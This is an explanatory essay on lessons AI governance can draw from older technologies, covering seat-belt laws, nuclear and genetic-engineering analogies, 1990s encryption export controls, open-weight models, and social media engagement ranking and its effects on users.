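# What AI governance can learn from social media and other technologies

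## What does it mean to borrow a lesson from an older technology?

A foundation model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and has many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished until other people adapt it to particular tasks, and its flaws pass into whatever they build on it. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. A model's developer is the company that trains it, as distinct from the many firms that build products on it.

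Universities once built many of the leading AI systems, but companies now build almost all of them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, industry produced 91.6 percent of the notable models of 2025 and academia produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The United States produced 50 notable models and China 30.

The rules for these models include laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and treaties, which bind governments. They also include developers' own rules about what users may do with a model, technical standards, and voluntary codes for companies. Courts apply older law to the new product, and the threat of a judgment can lead to large settlements. Anthropic settled one copyright case in 2025 for $1.5 billion. The people who write all these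 rules usually look at what happened with social media, medicines, aircraft, banks, cigarettes or nuclear reactors, and ask what worked.

A lesson's source domain is the older technology or industry it comes from. The part worth borrowing is a mechanism, meaning a rule or institution together with the causal steps by which it changes behaviour. The history of the car seat belt is a good reason to include the causal steps in that definition.

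### The rule and the mechanism

From January 1968, a US federal standard required lap and shoulder belts in the front outer seats of every new car. In a crash, the belts keep people from hitting the steering wheel or windshield or being thrown from the car, and they cut the risk of death in a car's front seats by about 45 percent. But few people wore them. A Transportation Research Board study requested by Congress cites a survey of cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years in which 9 to 16 percent of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1 to 6 percent wore both belts.

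Public education did little to increase seat belt use. In 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required most new cars to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. According to the National Academies, belt use reached 60 percent or more in some 1974 models, compared with about 28 percent in some 1973 models that had only buzzers and lights. But drivers hated the interlock, some disconnected it, and Congress abolished the requirement in 1974.

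Laws requiring people to wear seat belts eventually worked, and how they spread is as instructive as the laws themselves. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Transportation, ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the order if enough states made wearing a belt compulsory. This gave carmakers a reason to lobby for such laws, and they did. By 1992, 42 states had one, and observed belt use had risen from 14 to 62 percent. In 2025 it was 91.3 percent for adults in front seats, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). Belts also became more comfortable over those decades, so the laws don't explain the whole increase, but reviews cited by the National Academies associate most of it with use laws and highly visible policing.

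A country that copied only the 1968 rule requiring seat belts in cars would have ended up with unused belts. Success also required a device that works, a duty to use it, police who enforce that duty, and an industry with something to gain from it. If a legislature required only that chatbots come with parental controls, those controls could easily go unused too.

Dole's offer changed the carmakers' incentive structure, meaning what a firm gains and loses from each of its choices and who bears the rest of the cost. Some of that cost may be an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. For example, a Japanese study found that unbelted passengers in the back raised the risk of death for belted people in front nearly fivefold, because a crash throws the back passengers against the front seats. New technologies tend to have similarly lopsided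 effects. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of an innovation are mostly immediate, concrete and private, while its harms are mostly delayed, diffuse and collective.

### Why people reach for comparisons

When something new fits no established concept, people look for a familiar situation that resembles it. The Rockefeller Foundation describes metaphors as a way to "tame" the new. Ordinary citizens do this as readily as experts. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, because people who struggle to state their view of a complex system can often say what it is like.

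Lawyers have further reasons to draw comparisons, because courts in common-law countries reason from earlier cases and because extending an existing law to a new object is easier than renegotiating it. These points come from Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, a survey published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2023 and the fullest inventory of the comparisons in use. It sorts 55 comparisons into five groups by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what it is for (a weapon, an adviser) or how it affects the world (a pollutant, a source of unforeseen risks).

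The choice of comparison matters because each one makes some policies look natural and obscures others. Calling data oil suggests that it belongs to whoever extracts it and that states compete for it. Calling it labour suggests that the people who generate it have a claim to be paid, while calling it sunlight suggests that everyone should share it and makes individual privacy seem less important. Calling AI a "product" brings in product-safety law, which has little to offer on risks that arise during development, before anything is on sale. The comparison can also affect a company's legal liability. Section 230, a US law of 1996, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court might extend some of that protection to a chatbot if it likened the chatbot to a search engine, but would hold the company liable if it regarded the chatbot's answers as the company's own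 content.

According to Maas, metaphors influence five stages: what engineers and investors choose to build, which scholars study the effects, what reaches the political agenda, how policymakers frame the options, and how legislatures and courts respond. Most of the evidence comes from case histories, where it is hard to separate the effect of a word from the interests of the people using it. The one experiment in the survey suggests a real but limited influence. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures. Describing it as a "virus" shifted opinion towards public-health measures, but a majority still preferred law and order.

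Maas also holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That is fair, but lessons can be wrong because they make causal claims, and testing those claims is a separate task from collecting them. For example, the claim that "approval before sale would reduce harm from AI, as it did with drugs" may be false even if "AI is like a drug" is an illuminating way of looking at AI.

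### The Collingridge dilemma

A deeper reason to want lessons from elsewhere is the "dilemma of control", which the British historian of science David Collingridge (1980) described in his classic *The social control of technology*. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, firms, workers and customers have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

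A new technology's effects are hard to predict early on because they depend on how people use it. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) recall in *Pretrained AI Models* that Ford built the Model T as a passenger car, and rural Americans then used it to power washing machines, butter churns and wood saws. Collingridge put little hope in better forecasting and instead advised making decisions that people can later reverse, so that mistakes stay easy to correct.

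Since 1980, industrial countries have cut many kinds of pollution and flying has become extraordinarily safe. This record refutes the dilemma if it is taken literally to mean that control always comes too early or too late. Parson traces the error to Collingridge's assumption that a new technology brings harms nobody yet understands, when people often understand the harms already. A new factory process may emit a pollutant whose path through air and water chemists worked out long ago, so a regulator can act without waiting for the damage. Control was slow and bitterly contested when somebody first had to discover how the harm came about. In the 1970s, for example, Molina and Rowland found that chlorofluorocarbons, already in wide use, destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. So the question to ask about a new technology is whether it causes harm in new ways.

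A borrowed lesson can supply some of the missing knowledge. If a process that caused harm in an older industry is also at work in AI, people have already learned about it from that harm.

Lessons borrowed from older technologies should be more reliable about how AI developers will behave than about what their models will be able to do. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new concept and that nobody understands it well enough to draw confident analogies. That seems right about the models. Parson's account supports it, since he lists AI among the technologies so diffuse and so open to different uses that their risks are hard to know in advance. But much of what a regulator needs to predict is how companies will behave, and companies are not new. Nobody has to understand a neural network to expect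 that a firm will be slow to publish facts that might embarrass it.

Regulators also need to be able to act on what they learn. Civil aviation regulators could do so because the risk came from a modest number of standardised designs, competent organisations operated them, and no one influential opposed strict safety. The training of frontier models is similarly concentrated, but their use is not. As Varshney and colleagues point out, a new use for nuclear technology requires large and expensive facilities, while a great many people can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a new task.

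### Acting before harm and after it

Some rules, such as equipment standards and premarket approval, apply before harm occurs. Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Other rules apply afterwards, chiefly liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Each kind faces one side of Collingridge's dilemma. Early rules have to be based on forecasts, and by the time rules can be based on facts, people have suffered and the industry has grown strong enough to resist.

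Regulation has usually come late. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Parson is willing to call such episodes successes, provided the environment doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage before the rules take effect. Much the same condition applies to AI. Waiting is tolerable when harms are small, visible and reparable, but it is a poor plan when they cannot be undone.

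The division is not strict, since a firm that expects to pay for damage will take some care in advance. A rule that acts early can also be revised later, and should be if the people who wrote it knew too little at the time. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above fixed thresholds. According to Maas, this approach treated a fast-moving technology as far too static.

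### What the older industries have to offer

People who argue for borrowing a mechanism often point to three failures. One is hidden information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. New criteria and newly added companies may explain part of the drop, but scores also fell for most of the companies rated before, by 29 points for Meta and 14 for OpenAI. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

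Another is the externality, where a developer makes a decision and others bear the consequences. The last is competitive pressure. A precaution that takes three months may be manageable if every developer takes it but ruinous for one that takes it alone. Varshney and colleagues saw an early form of this in 2019, when researchers were competing for places on public leaderboards. They argued that such a race builds momentum that makes self-restraint unreliable. OpenAI had just withheld the largest version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and a student soon reported reproducing it. They based their argument on the psychology of goal-setting and the history of science, without measuring how AI companies behave, but it explains why so many proposals involve a rule that binds all developers at once.

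The table matches the main source domains with the failures that their mechanisms address.

| Source domain | Mechanism borrowed | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Duties to protect users, above all children, from harmful product design | Costs borne by others |
| Medicines | Premarket approval | Hidden information; competitive pressure |
| Civil aviation | Incident reports on accidents and near misses, which a separate body studies | Hidden information |
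| Finance | Third-party audits; industry bodies that police their members under a government agency | Hidden information; competitive pressure |
| Tobacco | Lawsuits that expose internal research and make companies pay | Hidden information; costs borne by others |
| Nuclear power | Licences, inspections and compulsory insurance | Costs borne by others |
| Biological research | Shared pauses and laboratory safety rules, often as a condition of funding | Competitive pressure; costs borne by others |

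## How can one tell whether a lesson will carry over?

A rule borrowed from another technology, such as the requirement that cars have seat belts, may depend on conditions that nobody thought to mention. Scholars in psychology, political science and history have proposed ways to find those conditions.

### Relations, conditions and differences

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that an analogy matches the relations between things rather than their individual features. One of her examples compares the atom to the solar system. In both, a heavy central body attracts a lighter one and so keeps it in orbit. It doesn't matter that the sun is hot and yellow and an atomic nucleus is neither. Gentner gave most weight to relations that form a connected system, especially a system of causes.

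By this standard, much of what people first notice about AI is irrelevant. Chatbots and social media both run on phones, appeal to teenagers and come largely from Californian companies, but a legislator can't use those similarities to judge whether a rule for one would work for the other. It would help to know whether both cause harm in the same way, with how a company earns its money shaping how it designs its product, and the design leading to the harm.

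A relation can also be too general to be useful. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI regulators can learn from research on why engineering students drop out, because universities and the AI industry share five traits: effects are out of proportion to causes, patterns emerge from interaction, feedback loops operate, people adapt to the rules, and early choices are hard to undo. These traits are relations, as Gentner requires, but cities and stock markets have them too. They support general advice, such as simulating a policy before adopting it, but can't show that any particular rule would work.

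In *What Is Lesson-Drawing?* (1991), the political scientist Richard Rose advised governments interested in borrowing a programme to build a model of how it works where it already exists, and then to estimate what would happen if they adopted it. A government can copy a programme, adapt it, combine parts of several, or take only the idea.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advise officials to list the similarities and differences before relying on a comparison, and to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976, when a new strain killed an American army recruit and officials thought at once of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Officials listing the differences would have noted that doctors now had antibiotics, which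 they lacked in 1918, and that the new strain had not spread beyond one army base.

These ideas combine into a test with four steps:

1. Name the mechanism. Write down the rule, who has to act on it, and each causal step from the rule to less harm.
2. List the conditions that each step needed in the source domain.
3. Check each condition for AI, and mark it as known, unclear or presumed.
4. For each missing condition, say what could replace it. If nothing could, drop the lesson or borrow less of it.

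The test usually leads to a revised proposal rather than a plain yes or no. For example, a law could require developers to turn on a chatbot's parental controls by default for children, so that the controls don't go unused.

### Four technologies and the AI they resemble

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer (2024) followed a process close to the middle steps of this test. He compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering with generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). The table gives his main criteria and answers, and the kind of AI he thinks each history fits.

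| Technology | Serious risk to safety or security | Military and civilian uses | Hard to enter the field | Physical parts to control | Kind of AI it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dangerous, expensive, and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes | AI with minimal risks |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No | A warning about AI that is dangerous and easy to build |
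| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | Dangerous and easy to build |

The column on physical parts matters most to his argument. Governments could not keep nuclear knowledge secret for long, so they concentrated on things they could watch, such as fissile material and test explosions. If powerful AI continues to need scarce hardware, governments could watch the hardware too.

If AI turns out to carry little risk, the internet is a better guide. The US government paid for much of the early research, handed the main network to private companies in 1995, and left technical standards to engineers. That suited a technology that posed no obvious danger to life when it was new. The drawback for the government was that the engineers could refuse its requests, as they did when it asked them to change internet protocols to make lawful access to communications easier.

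Vermeer compares AI that is dangerous but easy to build to genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, met at Asilomar in 1975, and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. The community was small and broadly agreed about the danger. By 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, the community was larger, more money was at stake, and the dispute was about ethics as well as safety. Calls for a new moratorium divided the field. Vermeer infers that a pause in AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, and he notes that even many people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause ignored it.

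Vermeer's questions are more useful than his yes-or-no answers. For example, he marks genetic engineering as having no military use because he is describing policy at the time of Asilomar and treats biological weapons as a separate subject. But Soviet scientists joined the Asilomar consensus while their government was running a secret biological weapons programme.

A single AI model can also resemble more than one of his cases. A frontier model in training depends on a huge stock of chips, which makes it somewhat like nuclear technology. Its developer may then publish its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and alter a copy, which makes the model much more like encryption software. So it makes more sense to compare one stage in a model's life with an older technology than to look for a match for AI as a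 whole.

### Comparisons that need less likeness

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues that critics of the nuclear comparison make too much of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. It accepts their points that a bomb is a single kind of weapon made from rare material, whereas AI is software that private companies build and that has uses throughout the economy. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI, and reviewed 43. Many of them use the comparison in ways that don't depend on the two technologies being closely alike.

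Some papers apply concepts from other fields to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory of nuclear deterrence to argue that states may hold back from a bid for AI dominance if their rivals could sabotage it. Stafford and colleagues combine the theory of arms races with that of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Whether that happens in AI depends on how well the model's assumptions fit AI companies, not on whether AI requires a physical material like uranium.

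Others draw warnings. Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that AI developers should not count on secrecy to keep rivals so far behind that safety research can wait until just before they build very powerful systems. Still other works argue that very ambitious proposals for AI deserve a hearing, because governments in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body.

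Hatz is right about using the analogy to supply concepts and widen the range of options, since neither use implies that a mechanism will work. But a warning such as "Secrecy failed at Los Alamos, so it will fail at AI companies" is a causal claim, and it needs the same test as a claim that something will succeed. It holds only if spies are capable, rivals can use what they steal, and the ideas are easy to carry away. These conditions probably all hold for AI companies, but someone has to check. Hatz also excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with nuclear history or making recommendations, so her sample leans towards people who found it useful.

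### A worked case: encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the US government classed it as a munition, and a company generally needed an export licence for each product and each foreign customer. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the US.

In the 1990s the export rules depended largely on the length of the key, measured in binary digits, or bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2^16, or about 65,000, times as many. Under a 1992 deal, companies could easily export software with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000).

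According to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an expert committee of the National Research Council, the government wanted only to delay the spread of strong encryption and to learn what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that in the long run they would be able to read less.

The limits on exporting strong encryption also held back security inside the United States, because companies tended to sell weak encryption everywhere. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have sold a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere, but that was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the weaker one.

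This chain of causes depended on at least four conditions. American companies dominated the market, so foreign buyers had few alternatives. Software came as a finished product from a manufacturer officials could identify. Customers tolerated weak security, and courts let the government treat code as equipment.

All four weakened during the 1990s. Foreign companies sold products that American companies were not allowed to export. Online commerce made security more valuable, and customers came to expect 128-bit keys. Programmers around the world wrote open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, so there was often no manufacturer to license. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers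 could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge it.

The courts settled less than people often suppose. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, claimed a free-speech right to publish his encryption code online. He won in a district court and on appeal in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the rehearing never happened because the regulations changed. Judges in other cases disagreed with each other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw the code as expression or as a working device.

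The government retreated in stages. In 1993 it introduced an encryption standard that gave officials a built-in way to read messages, but few people adopted it. In 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way of recovering keys within two years, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. In September 1999, as a bill to loosen the controls headed for the House floor, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would relax them itself. Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export most products regardless of key length after a technical review.

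The controls did lasting damage. Vermeer cites some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign rivals, while determined users abroad obtained strong encryption anyway. Engineers built a weak "export-grade" option into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security flaws linked to it in 2015 and 2023.

### Models that anyone can download

Export controls meant to keep an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, away from hostile states would already fail the market condition, because buyers have alternatives. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. One platform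 may not be typical, but these figures show that many buyers already use other suppliers. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, there is also no single supplier to police, and nobody can recall the copies.

A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to control than one whose weights have been published. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone, and the government later reversed its decision. A commentary published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, compared the order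 to the old controls on cryptography. But this order took effect at once, and an order about weights that were already published could not.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order backfired. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and promoted it as available across borders. But Z.ai cannot have trained that model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and the marketing. They also describe a loss of trust among foreign customers, which is a more plausible effect of the order.

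AI is easier to control physically than encryption was, because it depends on scarce, specialised chips, whereas encryption ran on ordinary computers. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment still cause meaningful costs and delays, but that such controls are unlikely to succeed where developers around the world share and adapt open models. The Biden administration made a similar distinction in its rule on exporting model weights, which covered only closed models, as another Just Security article notes.

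It is unclear whether courts would treat a model's weights as speech. Some judges treated source code as speech, partly because programmers write it and other people read it. Nobody writes weights or can read them in the same way, so a court might more easily regard them as a device.

AI models also differ from encryption in the harm they can do. Cryptography mostly protects the people who use it, and the National Research Council recommended in 1996 that the government encourage its wide use. A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore a good reason to doubt that a government can contain published weights, but it is no reason to think that publishing them is always safe.

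Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the best substitute for the missing conditions is to test what the model can do before deciding whether to publish them. Chip controls might slow the training of rival models. A delay also helps if defenders use the time.

Cryptography itself offers a current parallel. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and have consulted the government about what to disclose. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two attacks that did not affect systems in use.

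The companies are using the delay to prepare. They plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, has urged others to hurry too, with the support of eight technology companies.

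In the 1990s the government tried to hold back strong encryption, while these companies are holding back ways to break it, but both efforts depend on how soon someone else can supply the same thing. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too, and the companies acknowledge that labs outside the United States are doing such research. How much their secrecy helps depends on how many banks, hospitals and governments change their encryption before others find the same weaknesses.

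### How much a few cases can prove

Even people who know the encryption story well disagree about what it shows. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years, while Vermeer calls the history a cautionary tale. They disagree partly over how to measure success, since a policy meant only to delay something can succeed even if it is eventually defeated. Diffie and Landau criticized the controls and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, which makes their admission that the policy worked for so long somewhat more credible.

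Diffie and Landau also disagree with Vermeer about how one episode turned out. In the late 1970s the NSA wanted a say over academic research on cryptography, and the American Council on Education set up a committee on the problem. Vermeer writes that the talks produced a consensus that helped the early controls succeed. Diffie and Landau consider the NSA's effort a dramatic failure, because the agency had hoped for legal restraints and the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily submit papers to the agency for its opinion.

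We also can't rerun the period without the controls on encryption to see how much they slowed its spread. Diffie and Landau give two other reasons why encryption spread slowly: it was hard to build into communication systems, and it brought little benefit until nearly everyone had it. Some of the delay would therefore have happened without the controls. The same problem arises with chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard three years of American chip controls as a failure because Chinese developers narrowed the gap, but the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. The scholars Hatz reviewed have similar worries about nuclear history, because it is a single case and the surviving record may be biased.

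People can also choose the history that suits them. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. The same year, a statement published by Mozilla called for the kind of openness that had shaped the internet, and the Future of Life Institute called for a pause like the one geneticists had called for. Vermeer quotes Matthijs Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Vermeer picked his four technologies because influential people were already citing them and because they differ from one another. That is a sensible way to examine a debate, but it can't show how often lessons carry over, because it leaves out technologies that nobody cites.

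It helps to choose the mechanism first and then look for cases where it failed as well as cases where it worked. A rule that many governments have tried on many companies is also a safer source of lessons than a single famous event. Dozens of American states passed seat belt laws in different years, so researchers could compare states with and without them, whereas the Manhattan Project and the Asilomar conference each happened only once.

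## Do AI companies face the same incentives as social media companies?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about 98 percent of its 2024 revenue from advertising, while OpenAI earned around 5 percent of its revenue that way in late 2026. If social media caused harm because advertising funded it, most AI products should be less likely to cause the same harm. The evidence only partly supports this, because a company can have reasons to hold people's attention even without advertisers.

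### From advertising to ranking by engagement

A social media company gives its product away and sells advertisers access to the people who use it. Its revenue is roughly the number of users, times the hours each one spends, times the ads per hour, times the price of an ad. Most people who want an account already have one, too many ads drive users away, and advertisers set the price by bidding, so the company tries to increase the hours. It does this by raising engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, measured by time, clicks, replies or return visits.

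The main tool is the order in which posts appear. Someone who follows several hundred accounts can't read everything, so software has to put some posts first. The company has a record of what each person clicked on in the past, and it can train a model on that record to predict what she will do with a new post. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe, Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. It multiplied each probability *p* by a weight *w* and added up the results:

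score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

In the ranking code that Twitter published that spring, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a reader has a 10 percent chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.07, about 0.12. A political insult that she has a 4 percent chance of liking and a 2 percent chance of replying to scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29, so it ranks above the photo. The formula gave an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. It subtracted heavily for posts the reader was likely to report or ask to see less of, but few people bother to complain.

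The company then tests changes on random groups of users and tends to keep the changes that increase use. In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a plain list of the newest tweets. People who write posts also notice what spreads and write more of it, so users can end up angry even if nobody involved wants that.

### What the ranking did

None of this proves that the ranking harmed anyone, since people may click on things because they want them. Researchers once blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers to extremist channels, but later studies found that many viewers arrived through subscriptions and links from elsewhere.

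Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from users' own choices of whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary from one tweet to another), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

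Participants said they slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the newest political tweets to the ranked ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

Asking users what they want does not easily solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what each reader said they valued, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

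The audit covers a single moment and a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It is also unclear whether the effects last. Guess and colleagues changed people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on political polarization. But an experiment like that changes one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same, so it can't detect whether ranking has changed what people write.

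In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. This freed about an hour a day for the users, who spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. They became less polarized and slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they also knew less about the news. After the experiment they used Facebook less than the comparison group and valued it less, which suggests that habit had made it seem more valuable than it was.

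The most surprising result is that TikTok users would, on average, pay to have their whole campus taken off the app, themselves included. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments and a procedure that gives people no reason to misstate what something is worth to them. TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average if everyone else stayed on the app, and at $39 if many other students on their campus left. But the same users would pay an average of $24 to take the whole campus off TikTok. That average rises to $43 when non-users are included, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

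The students stay because everyone else does, and the reason they gave most often was fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same test on map apps in 2023, and people did not want those to disappear, so the result doesn't come from a general dislike of phones or from the wording of the question. The campus-wide shutdown would happen only if two-thirds of the students were recruited. In the Instagram version, participants put the chance of that at about 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely were more eager for the platform to disappear.

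This trap lets a company gain users by making life worse for people who don't use its product, even if the product is neither addictive nor bad.

### The dispute over teenagers

Many studies find that teenagers who use social media heavily have more mood and body-image disorders. Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*, call the correlation strong and say that the limited causal evidence also points to harm. But Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt replies that such averages hide serious harm to some adolescents because they combine television with Instagram and boys with girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers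 thinks that much of the correlation may arise because unhappy teenagers go online more. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

Some of the best causal evidence concerns college students rather than younger teenagers. Starting in 2004, Facebook opened to American colleges in groups, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. Most of those colleges got Facebook before it had a news feed, so ranking by engagement can't have been the main cause. The researchers point to students comparing themselves with others. Banning only engagement ranking might not reduce that harm.

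Facebook's response to its own research is more useful for a comparison with AI. According to Davies and colleagues, who draw on press reports and testimony to Congress, researchers at Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to the ranking could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. The company never adopted the changes widely, because they also reduced advertising revenue. Even if the average effect on teenagers is small, this episode shows how the company chose when its revenue and its users' interests conflicted.

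### Two ways of comparing AI with social media

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI and social media on 21 features. They share 12 and differ on 9.

| Group | Shared | Different |
|---|---|---|
| The medium | People and systems in separate places; records of what users do; personalization; content on any subject; use of AI; a simple surface over complex technology; decisions nobody can easily inspect | Social media connects users with each other and supplies endless content. A chatbot is itself the conversation partner, works by dialogue, usually gives one answer, and serves many purposes |
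| Control | Moderation of content; users decide how to act; users express themselves | Chatbot moderation is mostly invisible and happens before the user sees anything. Social media users can send and receive at once |
| Immediacy | Instant effect; the product recedes when not in use | None |

Appel concludes that the differences are mostly ones of degree. That is reasonable for content moderation, her subject, but it doesn't follow for incentives. Most of the shared features have little to do with how a company makes money. A telephone, for example, also joins people in separate places and works instantly. Records and personalization matter most here because they let a company learn what keeps a particular person coming back.

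On the other hand, chatbots don't connect users to each other, which is an important difference from social media. A student who quits ChatGPT doesn't lose touch with her friends, so the trap that keeps people on TikTok should be weaker for chatbots. A different form of it could still appear if students or job applicants feel they must use AI because their competitors do.

Some of the differences have also narrowed since Appel wrote. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, an endless feed of AI-generated videos, and OpenAI introduced Pulse, which prepares daily updates without the user having to ask a question.

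In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders name five attributes that made social media harmful and that they think AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly.

They correctly predicted that AI companies would come under pressure to put ads into conversations, and OpenAI now runs them. They particularly worry that users, who can scroll past an ad on a results page, can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because it is good or because the manufacturer paid.

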